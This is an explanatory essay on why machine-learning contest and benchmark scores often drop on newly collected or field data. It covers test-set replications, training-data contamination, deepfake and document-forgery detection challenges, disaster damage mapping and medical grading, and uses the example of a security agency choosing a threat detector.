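Neither check helps with a flawed dataset, since a model retrained on the invented X-ray images would again learn to recognise scanner A. The organiser can look for such flaws by auditing the data before the contest opens. Toufah and colleagues train a simple classifier on information that should be irrelevant, such as image size or the batch a case came from, and halt the project if the classifier's AUC reaches 0.60. A security agency could do the same with the scanner, date, operator and file size.

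An audit covers only the clues that someone thought to test. After Toufah and colleagues restricted one dataset to a single collection, the dataset passed their checks on image size and texture. They later found that the serial number in each patient's identifier predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.993, because records with the same diagnosis ran in long blocks. A model given only the images has no access to that number, and they did not test whether anything in the images varied with it. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not prove that a model used the clue.

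Missing records limit audits too. Public copies of brain scan datasets on Kaggle leave out patient identifiers, so people usually skip checking whether the same patients appear in both the training and test data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) recovered some identifiers by matching the images to an original release, but other sources in the same datasets never included them.

Entrants cannot scrape the answers in advance if their models are scored on cases that did not exist during the contest. The Konwinski Prize, for AI systems that fix software problems, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on problems reported in the meantime. But new cases do not remove a flaw in how an agency collects its data. If its staff again stage the weapons on scanner A, a model that recognises the scanner will score about 95% on the new images as well.

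## Do scores hold up on a newly collected test set?

When researchers score old models on newly collected data, the better models usually stay ahead, but scores often fall. The average drop was about 1.5 points on a reading test and about 12 points on an image benchmark, though much of the larger drop came from how the researchers chose the new images. Published tests are now less reliable because many language models have trained on the test questions.

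### How a replication works

To replicate a test set, researchers use the first team's records of where it got its material, how it filtered the material and who labelled it. They repeat those steps to build a new test set, then score the old models on it without retraining or adjusting them. They compare each model's old and new scores to see whether its performance holds up, and compare the two rankings to see whether the better models are still better.

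If a model scores lower on the new test, its builders may have overfitted the old one, or the new cases may be harder. Scoring many models from different years on both tests helps distinguish these explanations. The builders of later models had seen more results on the old test, so they had more chances to fit its quirks. If this adaptive overfitting were the main cause of the drop, progress that looked steady on the old test should level off on the new one.

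### Two image benchmarks

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new images from the same collection as the originals, and two team members labelled them in place of the students who had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, the team collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions.

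Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
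| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The order hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracies well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

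ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Both slopes are greater than 1. On CIFAR-10, a five-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 8.5 points on the new one. Later models, which had the most opportunity to overfit, generally lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is unlikely to explain the drops, but they concede that their method would miss overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

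They also offer a simple model of how harder images could lower every score but preserve the order. Each model has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the images become harder on average but σ stays the same, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. A model near 100% then loses fewer points than one near 50%, because the bell curve is thin at its ends.

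A slope greater than 1 could therefore come from harder images alone, and could also mask a little overfitting. Converting the table's accuracies to the bell-curve scale gives a fairer comparison. On that scale, all three CIFAR-10 models fall by between 0.44 and 0.48, although one lost 2.9 points of accuracy and another 12.5. On ImageNet, PNASNet falls slightly more than AlexNet, by 0.36 compared with 0.31. If PNASNet had fallen only as much as AlexNet, its new accuracy would have been about 1.5 points higher. So there may be a small amount of adaptive overfitting, but not enough to explain a drop of more than ten points.

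### How the choice of images made the test harder

Workers checked candidate images for ImageNet by looking at grids of photographs and selecting those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when they matched its selection frequencies, and 3.2 points lower when they required a frequency of at least 0.7. It was 2.1 points higher when they used the most frequently selected images.

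In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a bias in the matching used to build the matched set, which had looked like the fairest copy. They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins match the rigged ones on those ten flips, but in future they will land heads only half the time.

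Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are also partly luck. The original ImageNet team had already filtered out unclear images, but the new Flickr pool still contained many. If eight out of ten workers selected an image, that result was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new image than for an old one. Matching new images to old ones by selection frequency thus produced a test set whose images were less clear than the originals.

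Engstrom and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case. With *n* workers per image, a share *n*/(*n* + *c*) of the new set has the intended mix of clear and unclear images, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The constant *c* depends on how widely the images vary in clarity. If *c* is 4, 29% of the set would resemble the unfiltered pool with ten workers per image, and 9% would with 40.

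They then showed both sets of images to new workers, 40 for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. Correcting for this difference reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The correction relies on a statistical model of the workers' choices, but a second method with different assumptions gave a similar drop of 4.6 points. The bias also showed up in the first study's data, where matching on five workers instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

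After the correction, the slope was 1.01 ± 0.09. Later models now improved about as much on the new images as on the original ones, rather than more, so there is still no sign of the levelling-off that overfitting would cause. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, from other small differences in the images, or from bias that the correction missed.

An agency could easily make the same mistake with body scans. It might want new scans as difficult as its old ones, and measure difficulty by how many of ten officers spot the weapon. If the new scans are harder on average, the ones it picks to match the old scans will include too many on which the officers were lucky. The agency can detect this by showing the chosen scans to a second group of officers before it tests any models.

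### A reading test

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, which shares two authors with the image study, replicated SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The team took passages from 48 new articles, dated to match the originals, and paid online workers to write 7,938 questions and answers. The SQuAD leaderboard required entrants to upload their software, so the team could rerun more than 100 models exactly as submitted.

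Old and new F1 scores differed by only 1.5 points on average. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The top model, XLNet, stayed first, although its score fell from 95.1 to 92.3. Lower down, where scores were close together, one model dropped from 62nd to 71st.

The slope this time was 0.92, so the better models lost slightly more, as they would if their builders had overfitted. But people's scores also fell by 2.7 points on the new questions, as much as XLNet's did. Overfitting can't explain the drop in people's scores, so the new questions were probably a little harder or had less consistent answers. The models' scores also followed a straight line instead of levelling off among the best models. The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues likewise found little overfitting.

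The team then kept the procedure the same but changed the source of the passages. The models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while people lost no more than 3.0 points on any of them. Although XLNet fell from first to fifth on the reviews, models that did well on the original test still tended to do better, so an organiser who looked only at the rankings would have missed the size of the drop.

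### Training on the test questions

SQuAD also has a development set of questions published with their answers so that builders can check their progress. Nearly every model scored about the same on this set as on the hidden test. The builders of the three exceptions had trained them on the published questions.

Training on test questions is a form of leakage, not adaptive overfitting. The model receives the questions and answers directly, so rounding scores or limiting submissions doesn't prevent it. This leakage can happen by accident when a company trains a model on text from the web, and it can change the rankings because it helps only the models trained on the test questions.

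In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues looked for this problem in GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write a similar test, GSM1k, without help from AI. The writers produced 2,108 problems, and the team kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8k.

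The new test closely matched GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was no harder for them. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both tests.

Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop was consistent across almost all Phi and Mistral models, while the strongest models of mid-2024 showed almost none. For a model that is 80% accurate, the margin of error on 1,205 problems is about 2.3 points. An 8-point drop is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but a 2-point drop in a single model is little evidence of a real decline.

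Models that assigned higher probability to the old test's wording tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised it, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models did not assign the wording especially high probability, and the Llemma models showed almost no gap even though their training data included a few test problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some builders may have trained on very similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8k. The second practice is adaptive overfitting, so a replication can reveal a gap without showing its cause.

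A model can score lower on new problems and still have learned to solve many of them. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

### Testing on problems that did not exist

The Konwinski Prize (K Prize), described in the previous section, rules out training on the test because models in the first round had to fix software problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub after the deadline of 12 March 2025. Konwinski (2025) reported in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams entered that round. The winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

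All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* compares this with a top score of 75% at the time on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind with published problems. The gap does not measure how much training on the test had inflated scores, because the two scores came from different systems. K Prize entries ran offline with limited computing power, and the founder, Andy Konwinski, said in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* that the biggest laboratories' best models would have scored differently. Konwinski was also unsure whether the older test was contaminated or the new problems were harder. Running the same frozen systems on both tests would have helped separate the effect of the systems from that of the tests.

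SWE-bench Verified did not last much longer as a standard measure. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier test and kept 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI gave two reasons. First, many of the problems were faulty. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 problems made up 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that was not in the problem description. If the tests for all 82 problems rejected every reasonable solution, a system that otherwise wrote perfect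 code could score at most about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

Second, models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points on the full test, that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one case, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

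Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the true figure behind a score of 80.9% could be higher or lower. A model that has memorised a required function name can also pass a test that a more capable model fails, in which case the ranking partly reflects each model's training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer public test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but in July it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of audits and leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. For a threat detector, an agency could give these results to its evaluators instead of publishing them.

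A security contest that uses new, unpublished images avoids much of this risk the first time. If the agency later publishes the labelled test images, new models may have trained on them.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over between datasets much better than accuracy figures do. The image and reading replications support this, as does an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group made as different from ImageNet as it could while keeping the same size and number of classes. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that popular model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

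However, the group trained each design from scratch on ImageNot before testing it. The experiment shows that a design that does better on one dataset also does better on another when it is trained on each. An agency that deploys a contest winner without retraining it is using a model trained on the contest's data, and the ImageNot result doesn't show that such a model will keep its rank on different data.

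Hardt also warns that rankings have become less stable for language models, because builders no longer train them on the same data, and a weaker model may have had more training on the test task. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the top models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same additional training for a task before testing it, and finds that rankings are then much more consistent across benchmarks. This method compares what the models can learn, so an agency that plans to retrain a contest winner on its own scanner's images could use it to choose between finalists.

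A reliable ranking is good evidence that a model near the top is better than one near the bottom, but weak evidence about which of two models with close scores is better. PNASNet came first on the old ImageNet images and NASNet-A came fourth, but on the new ones both scored 72.2% and their order reversed. An agency can use rankings to decide which entries deserve more testing, but it should test several of the leaders further, not only the winner.

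### Why an agency needs the level

A ranking cannot show whether a model meets a fixed requirement. Suppose an agency needs a detector that finds at least 95% of weapons and gives false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases. Three hypothetical models each have a 5% false alarm rate, on both the original scans and newly collected ones. Weapons are harder to see in the new scans, so each model's detection rate falls by 0.4 on the probit (bell-curve) scale, about as much as accuracy fell in the image replications.

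| Model | Detection rate in the contest | Detection rate on new scans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 93.1% |
| B | 96% | 91.2% |
| C | 94% | 87.6% |

The models rank in the same order on the new scans as in the contest, but two met the requirement in the contest and none meets it now. The winner misses almost seven weapons in 100 instead of three. A drop of a few points matters most when a detector is very good, because it can double or triple the number of misses. For example, the best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%.

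The agency could lower model A's operating threshold to catch more weapons. If the model's outputs for weapons and for harmless cases both follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 95% of weapons in the new scans would raise the false alarm rate to 6.9%, so no threshold would meet both requirements. The extra 1.9 points would mean checking about 19,000 more people by hand for every million passengers screened. The agency can discover this only by measuring both rates on new data, because the ranking doesn't show that the threshold needs to change.

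The agency has to collect new scans and measure the drop for the model it wants to use, because subtracting a standard safety margin from contest scores would not be reliable. Recht and colleagues chose images from the same pool in three ways, and the change in average accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +2.1 points depending on the method. The effect on another kind of data could be larger or smaller.

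## What happens when field data differ or attackers adapt?

Models usually do worse on field data than on a contest's test data, and the drop is often far larger than adaptive overfitting would cause. In some 2026 tests, detectors for faked images and video did little better than guessing on material outside the usual benchmarks. The models' ranking stays much the same under some changes in the data but not others. Attackers can worsen the drop by looking for conditions in which a detector works badly.

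### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In December 2019 Facebook (now Meta), working with Microsoft and several universities, opened a $1 million Kaggle contest for models that detect deepfakes, here meaning videos in which software has swapped one person's face for another's. The contest closed in March 2020, after 2,114 entrants had submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

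*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers filmed paid actors and swapped their faces to make 119,154 ten-second training clips, about 84% of them fake. The public leaderboard used 4,000 more clips, half of them fake, with actors who did not appear in the training data. The final ranking used a "black box" set of 10,000 clips, again half fake. It contained 5,000 staged clips featuring another group of new actors and 5,000 genuine and fake videos from the internet. The organisers altered most clips in both test sets, for example by blurring them or laying text over them, and used a few alterations, such as a dog-face filter, only in the final set.

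Meta AI gives the best public accuracy as 82.56% and the winner's accuracy on the black-box set as 65.18%. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, so these figures come from different models, and no single model's accuracy is known to have fallen by 17 points. The next four prizewinners had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard.

The figures are probably not accuracies either. The dataset's website, run by Facebook AI, labels the same numbers "average precision", which is a different measure. The contest used log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the reported 65.18%. This suggests that someone converted the log loss into a percentage, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to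 the correct answers. A model that answered "50% likely to be fake" every time would get 50%. If 82.56% came from the same conversion, the best public log loss was about 0.192.

That number helps show where the drop occurred, because Dolhansky and colleagues also report the winners' log loss separately for the staged and internet clips. A lower log loss is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.693.

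| Final place | Entrant | Public rank | Log loss, new staged clips | Log loss, internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NtechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen years old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

On the new staged clips, the five winners averaged 0.190, almost exactly the best public score. If they had mainly fitted chance features of the public clips, they would have done noticeably worse on fresh clips that the organisers made in nearly the same way. Almost all of the drop came from the internet clips. The comparison is a little rough, since the public leader was not one of these five and one face-swapping method appeared only in the public set. The winners may still have overfitted mildly, as Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle, but that would not explain a drop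 of this size.

Models that score near 0.693 can still have learned something about internet deepfakes, because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The best AUC on these clips was 0.734, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model like that could help an expert decide which videos to examine first, but it is a poor basis for an alarm. When Seferbekov's model caught 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of the videos it flagged were fake. If half of the internet clips were fake, it also flagged about 77% of the genuine ones.

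Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that did well on staged clips also tended to do well on internet clips. Among the five winners, however, those that did best on staged clips tended to do worst on internet clips. This does not show that fitting the staged data harmed them. The five had the best combined scores, so an entry that was weak on one half had to be strong on the other to win.

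### Later contests and field tests

Some organisers now base most of the final score on unfamiliar data. DeepID, a 2025 contest on detecting forged identity documents, gave entrants invented cards to train on. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, by Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, reports how 26 teams did on more invented cards and on 20,000 images of real documents, some manipulated, which the organisers never released. Each model received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Scores on the real documents made up 70% of the total, and scores on the invented cards made up 30%.

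| Team | Invented cards | Real documents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight won, although it came third of these four teams on real documents. If the invented cards had counted for 20% of the score, Incode would have won, and at 10%, UAM-Biometrics would have. An agency that wants a detector for real documents should use the real-document column instead of the overall ranking.

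Sunlight had also noticed that the organisers saved genuine and forged training cards at different levels of image compression, an accidental clue like the timestamps in the "alien" signals contest. The team varied the compression during training, which should have made its model rely on the clue less, but the near-perfect score on invented cards is still somewhat suspect. No team's model beat chance on the hardest forgeries of real documents, in which the organisers had changed a single name or date.

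The SAFE challenge, also held in 2025, covered video made entirely by AI. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues explain in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* that entrants uploaded their models without seeing any of the test videos. The best team's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82 after ordinary processing such as resizing and recompression, which most videos shared online go through. Its detection rate fell from 84% to 66%. No detector could work at a false alarm rate below 1%.

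SAFE also kept seven of its 13 video generators, and about half of its sources of genuine video, out of the public leaderboard. The top five teams had an average AUC of 0.94 on the generators that counted towards the leaderboard and 0.84 on the others. For genuine video, the average was 0.89 on both groups of sources, so the difficulty lay mostly in unfamiliar fakes. The leaderboard showed a separate score for each of its generators, so entrants may have tuned their models to some of them, but the hidden group also included unusual material such as simulated workplaces.

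*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect face swaps in degraded images. Teams had 24 hours with the unlabelled test images and could submit once. The organisers then ran the top seven models on a private set with another face-swapping method and two more kinds of degradation. The winner's AUC fell only from 0.922 to 0.917, while the seventh-placed team's fell from 0.842 to 0.762. The team that led on the first set finished third.

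Hopf and colleagues saw no major shifts in rank, so they reasonably do not suspect that anyone tuned to the test images. But all the images came from one collection of celebrity videos, so the result is little evidence of how the models would perform on footage from elsewhere. They also chose AUC partly because it avoids setting a threshold for unfamiliar data, which an agency has to do. A sister contest on AI-generated images drew more than 500 participants. Its report, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), concludes that performance has improved substantially but that the problem is not yet solved.

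Tests outside the contests have produced worse results. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) evaluated seven detectors on generated videos of events such as disasters. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of real videos, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would have caught 5% of the fakes. The detectors' ranking on an existing public benchmark did not hold for these videos.

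For still images, *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) found that ten specialised detectors had detection rates 21 to 70 points below their averages on eight older benchmarks. General-purpose AI models such as Gemini did better as a group but detected only about 52% of the generated images, with 5.6% false alarms. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that detectors with near-perfect scores on an older benchmark (up to 99.6%) did much worse on deepfakes that were trending online.

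Commercial products have had trouble too. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes from social media in 2024 in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A high score on an older benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects current fakes. Collections like these may contain more difficult fakes than a typical day's uploads, so the results should not be read as average detection rates in use.

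### Damage maps for new disasters

After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, rescue teams used models from xView2, a contest on building damage. The contest had tested entrants on images from the same disasters as the training data. For *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024), Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan retrained the winning method on 14 disasters and tested it on five others. Scores for undamaged and destroyed buildings fell by only a few points, but the score for "minor damage" fell by roughly 20% and the score for "major damage" by roughly 50%.

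Gerard and colleagues also built a much simpler version of the winning method, with most of the contest-specific tuning removed. It failed in the same way, so the tuning was not the main cause. They suspect differences in the data. For example, most damaged buildings in the wildfire images are destroyed, while floods mostly leave minor or major damage. Minor damage also looks different on a large, expensive house than on a cheap one.

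Other tests on the same dataset had similar results. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), the best model on the original xView2 split did poorly on unseen disasters, where a less elegant two-step method was more reliable. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports significant drops in performance when models trained on xView2's data were tested on floods in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida and the Turkish earthquake. The rescue teams used different models, so these results don't measure the quality of their maps.

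The BRIGHT Challenge, which ran from March to May 2026, measured how much entrants' scores dropped on disasters that were not in the training data. Entrants had to combine a photograph taken before a disaster with a radar image taken afterwards to find each building, outline it and grade its damage. Each entry received a score from 0 to 1. The first ranking used hidden images from the disasters in the training data, and the final one used images from two new disasters, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

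*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leader of the first phase dropped from 0.513 to 0.069 in the second. The eventual winner scored only 0.182. The rank correlation between the two phases was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Teams could submit 20 times a day in the first phase, and Chen and colleagues think some overfitting to that leaderboard was unavoidable. But the score of the organisers' own baseline, a standard model with default settings, fell by 89%, from 0.184 to 0.021. The leading teams' scores fell slightly less, by 70–86%. The change of disaster is therefore enough to explain a drop of this size without any overfitting to the leaderboard. Two disasters are a small sample, though, and they also differed from the training data in season and sensor.

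Some of the loss was avoidable. The winning team adjusted its thresholds to the type of disaster, trained further on the unlabelled images of the new disasters, and combined several models. These steps raised its score from 0.110 to 0.182. A security agency could also try training on unlabelled scans, since a working checkpoint produces plenty of them, but a model trained on its own predictions may reinforce its errors. The second-placed team anticipated the drop by holding one disaster out of its training data, which cut its validation score from 0.267 to 0.148.

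### A medical contest with outside tests

Models can also transfer well to new data. In the 2020 PANDA challenge, 1,010 teams built models to find and grade prostate cancer in biopsy images from two European centres. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) then ran 15 of the leading models, unchanged, on images the teams could not access, from biopsies that other laboratories had prepared and scanned.

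The models' agreement with specialists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.931 on the contest's own final test, 0.862 on biopsies from the United States and 0.868 on new biopsies from Sweden. By this measure the models transferred well, and on a subset of the US cases they agreed with the specialists about as closely as general pathologists did.

The rates at a fixed threshold are less reassuring. These are the results for the model that Bulten and colleagues chose as representative:

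| Test data | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's final test | 99.7% | 7.1% |
| United States | 98.6% | 24.8% |
| Sweden, other laboratories | 97.7% | 15.7% |

The model still found nearly all the cancers, but its false alarm rate more than tripled on the US data. On the cases that US pathologists also reviewed, the model's false alarm rate was 25%, compared with 5% for the representative pathologist. Bulten and colleagues suggest that the teams had set their thresholds too low for the new data, because they had only the contest's data to work with. They propose recalibrating each model with samples from the place that will use it. A checkpoint with the same problem would have long queues, even if its detector could still tell threats from harmless items well.

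A later test gave more mixed results. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Gleason Grading Algorithms "in the Wild"* (2024) tested five of the top PANDA algorithms and two commercial ones on biopsy images crowdsourced from many places. The algorithms' agreement with pathologists ranged from 0.617 to 0.900, compared with 0.777 to 0.916 among the pathologists themselves. The commercial algorithms matched or beat the contest ones, so the weakest results probably came from a PANDA entry. Most of the contest models transferred to the new images, but an agency could not safely assume that every leading model from a contest will do so.

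### When a test score predicts field performance

In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications, models' old and new scores followed a straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, an agency could test a few models in the field and use the results to estimate the other models' field performance from their contest scores.

A simplified example shows when to expect such a line. Suppose a deepfake detector can use two clues. Clue A comes from the forgery itself, such as a seam around the face. Clue B is a by-product of how the organiser prepared the fakes. Each clue varies from video to video along a bell curve, independently of the other, and either one alone gives a detection rate of 90% with 10% false alarms. Model 1 uses only clue A, model 2 uses only clue B, and model 3 gives them equal weight. With the alarm threshold midway between genuine and fake, the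 detection rate is

Φ((*u·a* + *v·b*)/√(*u*² + *v*²))

where *u* and *v* are the weights a model gives to the clues, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the clues in the fakes (1.28 each in the contest), and Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Model | Contest | Both clues half as strong | Clue B missing | Fakes imitate genuine videos on clue B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clue A) | 90% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
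| 2 (clue B) | 90% | 74% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 (both) | 96.5% | 82% | 82% | 50% |

When both clues weaken by the same factor, the number inside Φ shrinks by that factor for every model, so all the models lie on one line and keep their order. When clue B disappears, the contest winner falls behind model 1. Model 1 is as accurate as before, while model 2, which tied with it in the contest, now does no better than chance. This is called underspecification: several models fit the training and test data equally well but rely on different clues, so they behave differently on other data. A larger test set of the same kind would not separate models 1 and 2.

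In SAFE, for example, the two best teams, from the University of Naples and the Politecnico di Milano, had almost equal AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. When the genuine videos came from car dashboard cameras, the Naples model still scored 0.88, but the Milan model scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. With roughly 50 videos from each genuine source, so wide a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Breaking scores down by source can reveal such differences if the organiser has collected videos from the right sources.

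Contest scores are most likely to predict field results when the field data are a harder version of the test data and the competing models learned from similar data. They predict poorly when the field data lack a clue that only some of the models use. An agency rarely knows in advance which case it faces. When models from the Deepfake Detection Challenge and BRIGHT were tested on unfamiliar data, good scores carried over to a useful extent in the first but only weakly in the second.

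### Attackers choose the shift

Attackers change their behaviour in response to the detector, whereas retail sales in the M5 contest changed for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. The last column of the table shows why adaptation can be worse. Once forgers learn to make fakes that look genuine on clue B, model 2 misses 90% of them, which is far worse than guessing. Genuine videos have not changed, so the false alarm rate stays at 10%, and an agency that watched only its alarms on ordinary traffic would not notice the problem.

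The winning models in the Deepfake Detection Challenge were vulnerable to deliberate attack. Before their code became public, researchers from universities in Oxford, Munich and Singapore tried to trick them and, according to Meta AI, found ways to make them miss fakes and raise false alarms. Meta AI does not say how often the attacks worked or how much effort they took, so it is unclear how serious the weakness is. False alarms can also help an attacker, for example by discrediting a genuine recording or wearing out the staff who check each alert.

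Newer detectors have similar weaknesses. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites work in which small, deliberate changes to images defeated detectors that otherwise performed well. Hopf and colleagues warn that forgers could deliberately degrade an image to avoid detection. The SAFE results make this plausible, since processing that barely changed how a video looked often lowered the detectors' scores.

Publishing a winning model also lets attackers test forgeries before using them, so its detection rate on a fixed set of fakes does not show how well it would perform against them. Entrants face a daily limit on submissions, but anyone with a copy of the model can score as many forgeries as they like and use only one that passes. Suppose the model detects 90% of fakes, and each version of a forgery has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is 1 −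 0.9^*k*, which reaches 90% with 22 versions. Against a 99% detection rate, the attacker would need about 230 versions for the same chance. Versions of the same forgery tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise these numbers, but an attacker who learns from each score would need fewer.

Keeping the code secret makes it harder for attackers to rehearse, but does not prevent it. Facebook also released its training data, and most of the prizewinners used the same family of image-recognition network, EfficientNet, so a forger could train a similar model and practise on it. Rehearsal is harder for smugglers, because a failed attempt at a real checkpoint could end in arrest, and to practise against a body-scanner model they would need images from a suitable scanner as well as the software. An agency therefore has reason to guard its scans as carefully as its models.

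Attackers can also exploit a known list of test threats by choosing a threat that is not on it. An average score over many threats reflects performance against an attacker who picks among them at random, whereas one who looks for weak points will use the threats the model handles worst. In SAFE, the DASH team from Sungkyunkwan University had an overall AUC of 0.88, but only 0.62 on two of the 13 generators. A forger who knew this would use one of those two. The organisers hid the generators' names on the public leaderboard, which made it harder for entrants to tune to particular generators and would also keep this information from forgers.

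The traces a model relies on go out of date even if nobody studies them. The Deepfake Detection Challenge covered face swaps made with 2019 methods. Video that AI generates from only a text description contains no swapped face, so it may lack the traces that the winning models learned to detect.

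## Does a winning score answer the agency's question?

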